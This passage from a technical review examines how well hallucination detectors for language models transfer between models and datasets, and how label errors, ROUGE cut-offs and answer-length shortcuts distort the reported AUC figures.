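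An observer's task should be easier when the evidence comes with the question. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested this setting on RAGTruth. Their observer reads the document, question and answer, and a linear probe scores its middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer. Four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters had AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave AUCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, though Rathmayr and colleagues tried just one prompt. The next table breaks down the results for the largest observer by the model that wrote the answers.

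| Answers written by | Base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| All six pooled | 34.9% | 0.894 |

The pooled AUC is higher than the average of the six, which is 0.857. This is the pooling effect described earlier, with language models in place of datasets. With these counts, a rule that ranked answers only by the base rate of the model that generated them would have a pooled AUC of 0.72. For a company that uses one model, the average is more relevant.

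All six models also appear in the probe's training data. To test the probe on an unseen model, Rathmayr and colleagues refitted it with one model left out at a time. All six models answered every prompt in RAGTruth, so the probe could still train on other models' answers to the test prompts. One version of the test therefore removed those prompts from the training data too. In that version, AUC changed by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual models. They estimate that leaving a model out lowers AUC by no more than about 0.02.

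This is good evidence that the probe does not need training on a particular model's writing to work on that model. It is weaker evidence that the probe would work on a new family of models, because removing Llama-2-13B still leaves writing from the 7B and 70B versions in the training data. Only Mistral has no close relative among the six models. CHORD's main test is stricter because it holds out a whole family.

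The probe still depends on the observer it was fitted on. Rathmayr and colleagues expect a probe fitted on one observer to fail on another, though they did not test this. Even a change in the same observer's numerical precision, which they made by accident during development, lowered AUC by 0.02 to 0.16.

A detector can also use an observer's probabilities instead of its activations. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) used a small model, TinyLlama, to measure how surprising each word of an answer was. It used a second model to check whether the document supported each sentence, and added simple text features, such as whether a word appeared in the document. A recurrent network, which carries information from word to word, combined these into a score for each word.

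The network had an AUC of 0.840 when trained on outputs from all six RAGTruth models. Leaving out the tested model's outputs during training lowered the AUC by 3.8%, to about 0.808. This removes about 9% of the detector's advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5), which is still a small loss. These AUCs are for classifying words rather than whole answers, so they are not comparable with the 0.857 above.

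### Reusing a detector of output probabilities

Token probabilities mean the same thing in every language model, so a detector that uses them may transfer from one model to another. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a detector, a small network called LOS-Net. At each step of an answer, LOS-Net receives the 1,000 highest token probabilities in order, along with the probability and rank of the token that the model wrote. Because the probabilities are sorted, the models do not need to share a vocabulary.

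When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied LOS-Net to a new model without further training, it detected some hallucinations but did not beat simple scores that need no training, such as average token probability. After they fine-tuned it on the new model's labelled answers for ten epochs, or passes through the data, it beat the best of these scores in 15 of 18 transfers between models.

Fine-tuning took less than a minute but required labels from the new model, so this result is closer to refitting than to transfer. The fine-tuned network also beat one trained from scratch for ten epochs in 16 of the 18 cases. Normal training takes more than 300 epochs, so this shows that starting from the old weights speeds up early training, but not that it leads to a better final detector.

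LOS-Net ignores which tokens the probabilities belong to. If a model gives similar probabilities to "big" and "huge", either word may be fine, but similar probabilities for "big" and "small" could mean that the model lacks the fact. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* adds the tokens' identities in a detector called GURI. GURI gives each token's text a fixed random code, which is the same for every language model, and uses it alongside the token's probability.

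The paper trained GURI and LOS-Net on one language model and tested them on another, with no training on the new model, using Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3-8B. The averages below were calculated from its full results. "Confidence" is whichever of several simple summaries of the new model's token probabilities performed best on that model's validation data.

| Dataset | Confidence | LOS-Net, transferred | GURI, transferred | GURI, trained on the new model |
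|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Natural Questions with passages | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

GURI beat Confidence in 17 of 18 transfers, and LOS-Net beat it in seven. Overall, a transferred GURI kept a little under half of the advantage over Confidence that it would have had with labels from the new model. GURI's one failure was the transfer from Ministral to Llama on HotpotQA, where its AUC was 0.497. The reverse transfer had an AUC of 0.689, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

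Confidence may be an unusually weak baseline here. The models had to keep writing after they had finished answering, so all the stored answers are exactly 100 tokens long, and the detectors read the extra text too. A trained detector can learn to discount that text, but the confidence baseline averages over all the tokens. The paper did not test answers that stop at the normal point.

GURI's advantage disappeared when both the dataset and the model changed. For transfers between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, its average AUC was 0.733 with the same model but 0.621 with a different one, compared with 0.623 for Confidence. For transfers to or from Natural Questions, where the model also received a passage, GURI's AUC was 0.510 when the model changed too, compared with 0.591 for Confidence. A developer who moves to both a new model and a new kind of question would do at least as well with the simple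 Confidence score.

### How a better model changes the test

A new model is usually a better one, which changes the test data as well as the detector's input. Most obviously, there are fewer errors to test on. At the error rates in RAGTruth, finding 200 hallucinated answers would take about 360 answers from Mistral-7B but 2,150 from GPT-4. The test set has only 42 hallucinated answers from GPT-4, so AUC estimates for that model are imprecise. When Rathmayr and colleagues combined their probe with a second detector, the AUC on GPT-4's answers rose to 0.872, with a 95% interval from 0.807 to 0.930.

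The probe alone had a positive-class F1 of 0.763 on the pooled answers at a threshold of 0.5, but only about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Much of that drop comes from the lower base rate of hallucinations. A detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and flags 16% of correct answers has an F1 of 0.76 when 35% of answers are hallucinated, as in the pooled set, and 0.49 when 10% are.

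The remaining drop and the lower AUCs both suggest that the two GPT models' errors are harder to detect. A better model tends to fix the errors that are easy to detect first. Suppose an old model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. A detector separates 300 of these errors from the correct answers with an AUC of 0.95, and the other 100 with an AUC of 0.65, so the overall AUC is 0.875. If a new model leaves 20 of the easy errors and 80 of the hard ones, the overall AUC falls to 0.71, although the detector's AUC on each kind of error is unchanged.

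To check whether a detector's AUC fell on a new model because the mix of errors changed, researchers could take only the questions that both the old and new models got wrong and compare each model's wrong answers with the same set of correct answers. If the AUC is similar for the two models, the drop on the full test set comes from the mix of errors. If the new model's wrong answers are more convincing than the old one's, the detector's AUC on these shared errors would be lower for the new model.

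Larger models are not always harder to check, though. CHORD's average AUC rose from 0.794 on Llama-3.2-3B to 0.830 on Llama-3.3-70B, and the probes of Obeso and colleagues did slightly better on the 70B model's own long answers than on the 8B model's. Both detectors use activations from the model that wrote the answer. A larger model's errors may look more plausible to an outside reader, but its activations may still separate them from correct answers at least as well as a smaller model's do. The evidence for this is only suggestive because it comes from different studies and few models.

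GURI hardly tests transfer between models of different accuracy. Its three models got between 39% and 41% of the answers wrong on TriviaQA, and their error rates on the other two datasets differed by no more than about eight percentage points. A detector probably transfers more easily between models of similar ability than to a much better one.

Newer models may also decline to answer more often, and the studies treat refusals differently. Suppose a model gives 700 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and declines 200 times. Deng and colleagues count refusals as truthful, so the base rate of hallucination would be 10%. OpenHalDet excludes them, which gives 12.5%. GURI labels an answer as hallucinated unless it contains the reference text, so nearly all the refusals would count as hallucinations and the base rate would be about 30%. A detector's F1 could differ noticeably between these three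 methods even if its scores stayed the same.

### Recent and closed models

The most recent models in these transfer tests are small or medium-sized open ones, such as Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. All six RAGTruth models date from 2023, and two of them, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, are closed. GURI's paper includes GPT-4.1, with an average AUC of 0.718 for GURI and 0.674 for LOS-Net. However, both detectors were trained on GPT-4.1's own answers, so this is a refit rather than a transfer test. None of the transfer tests includes a closed model released in 2026.

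They also cover only models that generate one token at a time. LLaDA, the diffusion model in *The Detectability Gap*, fills in its answer over several passes, so the catch rates reported for it don't reliably predict how well a detector would do on Llama or GPT-4.

An observer is the only one of the four approaches that a user can apply to a closed model that returns only text. It seems likely to work better on answers based on documents, because it can compare the answer with the evidence. When a new model answers from memory, it may draw on many facts that the observer lacks, so the observer could flag correct but obscure facts as hallucinations. A user could look for these false alarms by checking a sample of flagged answers, but that sample would not include hallucinations the observer missed.

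## Wrong labels and shortcuts in the test data

A low AUC on new data can mean that a detector has failed or that the labels are wrong. Researchers usually label thousands of answers automatically, and the common methods give different labels to many of them.

### Labelling a correct but wordy answer

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-evaluates detectors under different labels, gives an example. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The language model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813."

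Exact match accepts only answers identical to the reference, so it rejects this one. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, which here is the single word "1813". That is one of the answer's 12 words (precision 0.08) and all of the reference (recall 1), so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. *The Illusion of Progress* counts any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, no correct answer longer than five words can reach 0.3.

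A language model acting as judge should accept the sentence about Austen, because the judge's prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* includes a full-sentence answer as an example of a correct one. Human annotators should accept it too, because the annotator instructions in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) allow extra detail if the meaning stays the same.

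The table also includes a wrong answer about the length of a television season, taken from *The Illusion of Progress*. The last two rows give the labels that the instructions require.

| Method | "… published in 1813" (reference: 1813) | "23 episodes" (reference: 24 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | hallucinated (0.15) | correct (0.50) |
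| ROUGE-L recall, cut-off 1 | correct (1.00) | hallucinated (0.50) |
| Language model as judge | correct | hallucinated |
| Human annotators | correct | hallucinated |

ROUGE-L recall labels both correctly because it ignores the answer's length. But it would also mark "1811, 1812 or 1813" as correct, a weakness that Santilli and colleagues point out.

### The labelling cut-off is a second threshold

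Santilli and colleagues list the cut-offs in earlier papers. Several used 0.5 for ROUGE-L, and others tried values from 0.1 to 1. The sentence about Austen counts as correct at a cut-off of 0.1 and as a hallucination at 0.3.

Suppose a detector gives eight answers scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the answers' overlaps with their references are, in the same order, 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15, 0.40, 0.35, 0.67 and 1.

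| Labelling cut-off | Base rate | Best detection threshold | Macro-F1 at a detection threshold of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.35 | 0.73 |

Every row has the same answers, the same scores and an AUC of 1. A researcher who tuned the detector with one cut-off and tested it with another would see macro-F1 fall and might blame the new data.

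The choice of labeling method can greatly change the measured base rate of hallucinations. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the base rate for Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA is 71% with ROUGE labels and 35% with a judge's labels. A calibrated detector with no signal, tuned for macro-F1, would flag every answer under the ROUGE labels and none under the judge's.

Santilli and colleagues found that the cut-off that agrees best with human judgements varies between datasets and depends heavily on how wordy the answers are, so using one cut-off everywhere does not solve the problem. A poorly chosen cut-off can give nearly every answer the same label.

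### The same detectors with different labels

*The Illusion of Progress* tests six detectors that need no labelled training data. It uses 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions without passages), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, also without passages. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered the questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Perplexity uses the average token probability. Length-normalized entropy and semantic entropy use ten sampled answers, and EigenScore measures how much the activations differ between such samples. LogDet and eRank measure how widely activations spread within one answer.

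Three human annotators also labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, in a sample weighted towards cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The paper reports precision, recall and an agreement score consistent with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. These figures imply the counts in the next table.

| Labels | Hallucinations found (of 70) | Correct answers marked hallucinated (of 130) | Precision | Kappa |
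|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 67 | 24 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 67 | 100 | 0.401 | 0.142 |

ROUGE rarely missed a hallucination, but it rejected most of the correct answers. On a random sample, both methods would probably make fewer errors.

The next table gives each detector's AUC averaged over the three datasets, for answers to prompts without examples. In the last row, the score is the length of the answer.

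| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
| LogDet | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.520 |
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

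With ROUGE labels, answer length beats all six detectors on both models. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is best on both.

Among the six methods, the largest fall is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUC drops from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% drop from the original AUC. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. On the same answers, eRank falls from 0.925 to 0.678, EigenScore from 0.873 to 0.669 and semantic entropy from 0.836 to 0.729. Three of the six methods improve on average with Llama, so the paper's conclusion that all methods drop steeply is too strong.

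None of the 216 AUCs in the paper's two full tables is below 0.5, although several are within 0.02 of it. This suggests scores were reversed wherever that gave a higher AUC. If so, even the judge-based figures for the weaker detectors are slightly too high.

Answer length still detects hallucinations fairly well with the judge's labels, because wrong answers tend to be longer. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUC of 0.713 with Mistral. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. A new detector should therefore have to beat answer length, which takes almost no compute.

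### When labels and detectors make the same mistake

Some detectors score an answer by the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.9 for a one-token answer and 0.28 for a 12-token answer. Such a detector rates the sentence about Austen as a likely hallucination because it is long. ROUGE mislabels it as a hallucination for the same reason, so the test counts the detector's mistake as a success.

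Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect with eight detectors, seven labelling methods, four datasets and four language models. They also collected four human judgments on each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Two model-based methods, a prompted judge (Qwen2.5-72B) and AlignScore (a small model trained to compare texts), produced the labels that best matched the human ones. Several detectors' scores and most of the overlap-based labels correlated with answer length. Length alone was competitive with the detectors under the overlap-based labels but came last under the model-based ones. Length did worse in this study than in *The Illusion of Progress*, perhaps because Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less variation in length.

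They also derive what label errors do to AUC. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their result simplifies to

Measured AUC = 0.5 + (c + h − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

where *c* is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *h* is the share labelled hallucinated that really are hallucinated. With both at 90%, a true AUC of 0.85 appears as 0.78. Random errors pull every detector towards 0.5 but leave their expected order unchanged, as long as c + h is above 1.

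ROUGE's errors cannot all be random. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, ROUGE labels 92.2% as hallucinated, while the judge labels 61.0%. If the judge is right, at most 61.0/92.2 of the answers ROUGE labels as hallucinated really are, so *h* is at most 0.66. If the errors were random, even a perfect detector's AUC would then be at most 0.83, but answer length reached 0.934.

Length is only one factor that could affect both the detector's scores and the errors in the labels. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could both raise a detector's uncertainty and lower a response's overlap with the reference. Using the same language model as judge and as part of the detector could also inflate the detector's measured performance. Label errors that contradict the detector's scores would make it look worse than it is.

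### Refusals and unclear answers

*The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, whereas CHORD counts them as truthful and OpenHalDet excludes them. This choice affects the base rate of hallucinations most when a model often refuses. With five examples in the prompt, Llama declined 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions and answered about 759 correctly. The base rate is 82% if refusals are counted as hallucinations, 76% if they are excluded and 59% if they are counted as truthful. Without the examples, Llama declined only 447 times, so changing the prompt can also change the base rate.

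Refusals also affect AUC. If a model refuses in much the same words every time, its refusals have low semantic entropy, which usually suggests a correct answer. Labeling them as hallucinations would therefore lower the detector's AUC, and labeling them as truthful would raise it. Excluding refusals avoids this problem, but then the test doesn't measure how often the detector flags the refusals it will encounter in use.

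Filtering can also remove unclear answers from the data. Li and colleagues drop invalid annotations, and Deng and colleagues keep only answers where the judge's output contains a readable verdict. If the dropped answers are also harder for a detector to classify, the test set is easier than real use.

### Hallucinations written to order

Some test sets use wrong answers that were created deliberately, rather than mistakes a model made while trying to answer. *HaluEval* (2023) contains 30,000 hallucinated samples from an automatic process designed to produce them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) builds its hallucinated samples by altering correct ones. Such answers can differ from correct ones in style, and a detector may learn to recognize that difference instead of hallucinations.

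In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other models. They report that four of the datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. Their control, TXTEMB, measures how similar the hallucinated answer's words are to the reference's, giving rare words more weight. It does not use the language model's internal activations. The table compares TXTEMB with the probe SAPLMA and with their own probe, DRIFT, which uses changes in activations between upper layers.

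| Dataset | Ready-made answers in the prompt | TXTEMB | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal cases | yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu (medical) | yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | no | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | no | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Comparing words works better than DRIFT on HaluEval. When the language model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Some of that drop may be because natural mistakes are harder to detect, but it is still the paper's best evidence that the original score does not carry over to real use.

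TXTEMB's weakness as a control is that it needs the reference answer. A classifier given only the answer under test would show more directly whether style predicts the label. The linear probe of Lee and colleagues, which had an AUC of 0.952 on supplied answers, would also need to be compared with such a classifier.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu apply three checks to AUCs above 0.85:

- The lower limit of the AUC's bootstrap interval must be above 0.80.
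- Shuffling the test labels 30 times should give an average AUC near 0.5.
- The AUC must exceed TXTEMB's on the same dataset by more than 0.05.

Three of the eight results in the verification table pass, all on HaluBench: DRIFT (0.915), a probe called Approach F that compares activations before and after the answer (0.966), and an ensemble that includes both (0.956). The other five are on HaluEval and MedHallu and include two AUCs of 1.00.

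The second check, shuffling the labels, adds little because it gives an AUC near 0.5 for almost any scores, including those behind the results that the paper rejects as artifacts. Two of the three results that passed are also doubtful, because they use Approach F, which the paper elsewhere describes as needing ready-made answers in the prompt, and HaluBench is supposed not to have these. The third result is from DRIFT. SAPLMA did about as well as DRIFT on HaluBench but is missing from the verification table.

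Several of the paper's figures conflict. DRIFT's AUC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in the verification table. TXTEMB's AUC on HaluBench is 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another. If 0.77 is right, the words alone predict hallucinations better on HaluBench than on MedHallu or TruthfulQA, although DRIFT still clearly outperforms TXTEMB.

Rathmayr and colleagues reached AUCs of almost 0.9 on RAGTruth with linear probes on observer models, so the near-chance results there do not show that its hallucinations are undetectable. They trained their probes on far more than the 400 answers that Hussain and Kantarcioglu had.

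### Judges make mistakes too

Using a language model instead of ROUGE to label answers can still produce wrong labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a human check showed that the judge wrongly rejected 24 of 130 correct answers, though many of those cases were chosen for being contentious. Li and colleagues state that OpenHalDet's labels are not human-certified.

Judges did better in *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, where GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 sampled answers. That may still be too low when hallucinations are rare. If 5% of answers are hallucinated and the judge mislabels a random 3% of each class, 37% of the answers it labels hallucinated are actually correct. By the formula above, a true AUC of 0.90 would then be measured as 0.75.

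Human labels are also imperfect. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined summaries on which language models disagreed with the original human labels. The two agreed on 88% of the cases from one dataset and 83% from another, and the models' accuracy rose under the revised labels. But they reviewed only these disagreements, so the revision could hardly have lowered the models' accuracy.

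For question answering with short references, the evidence favours a judge over ROUGE F1. Santilli and colleagues still recommend checking a judge against human labels before using it on a new task or dataset.

### Label errors that look like transfer results

Suppose a detector has a true AUC of 0.85 on both the source and target datasets. If 95% of the source examples given each label are labelled correctly, the measured AUC there is about 0.82. If the target's labels are as poor as ROUGE's in the human check (*c* = 0.91 and *h* = 0.40), random errors would give a measured AUC of about 0.61. A researcher would report that the detector failed to transfer, although it works equally well on both datasets.

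Labeling errors shared across datasets can make a detector seem to transfer better than it does. With ROUGE labels, the length of Mistral's answers alone gives an AUC of 0.934 on NQ-Open, 0.860 on SQuAD and 0.929 on TriviaQA, so a probe that had learned only to recognize long answers could seem to transfer almost perfectly between the three. With the judge's labels, the AUCs fall to 0.634, 0.624 and 0.673.

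A shortcut can also reverse between datasets. In PARALLAX, DRIFT had an AUC of 0.725 on HaluBench when trained on HaluEval, but 0.307 when trained on RAGTruth. This could happen if hallucinated answers were longer than correct ones in one dataset and shorter in the other, though Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test that explanation.

Random errors in the target's test labels lower the AUC of both a transferred detector and one trained on the target, so comparing the two helps a researcher avoid mistaking label errors for failed transfer. But both detectors may have learned answer length, which can make transfer look successful when it isn't. To check for this, a researcher can report the AUC of answer length alongside theirs and have people label a few hundred target answers. If the transferred detector's lead over length disappears on the human labels, it has probably not transferred anything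 useful about hallucination.
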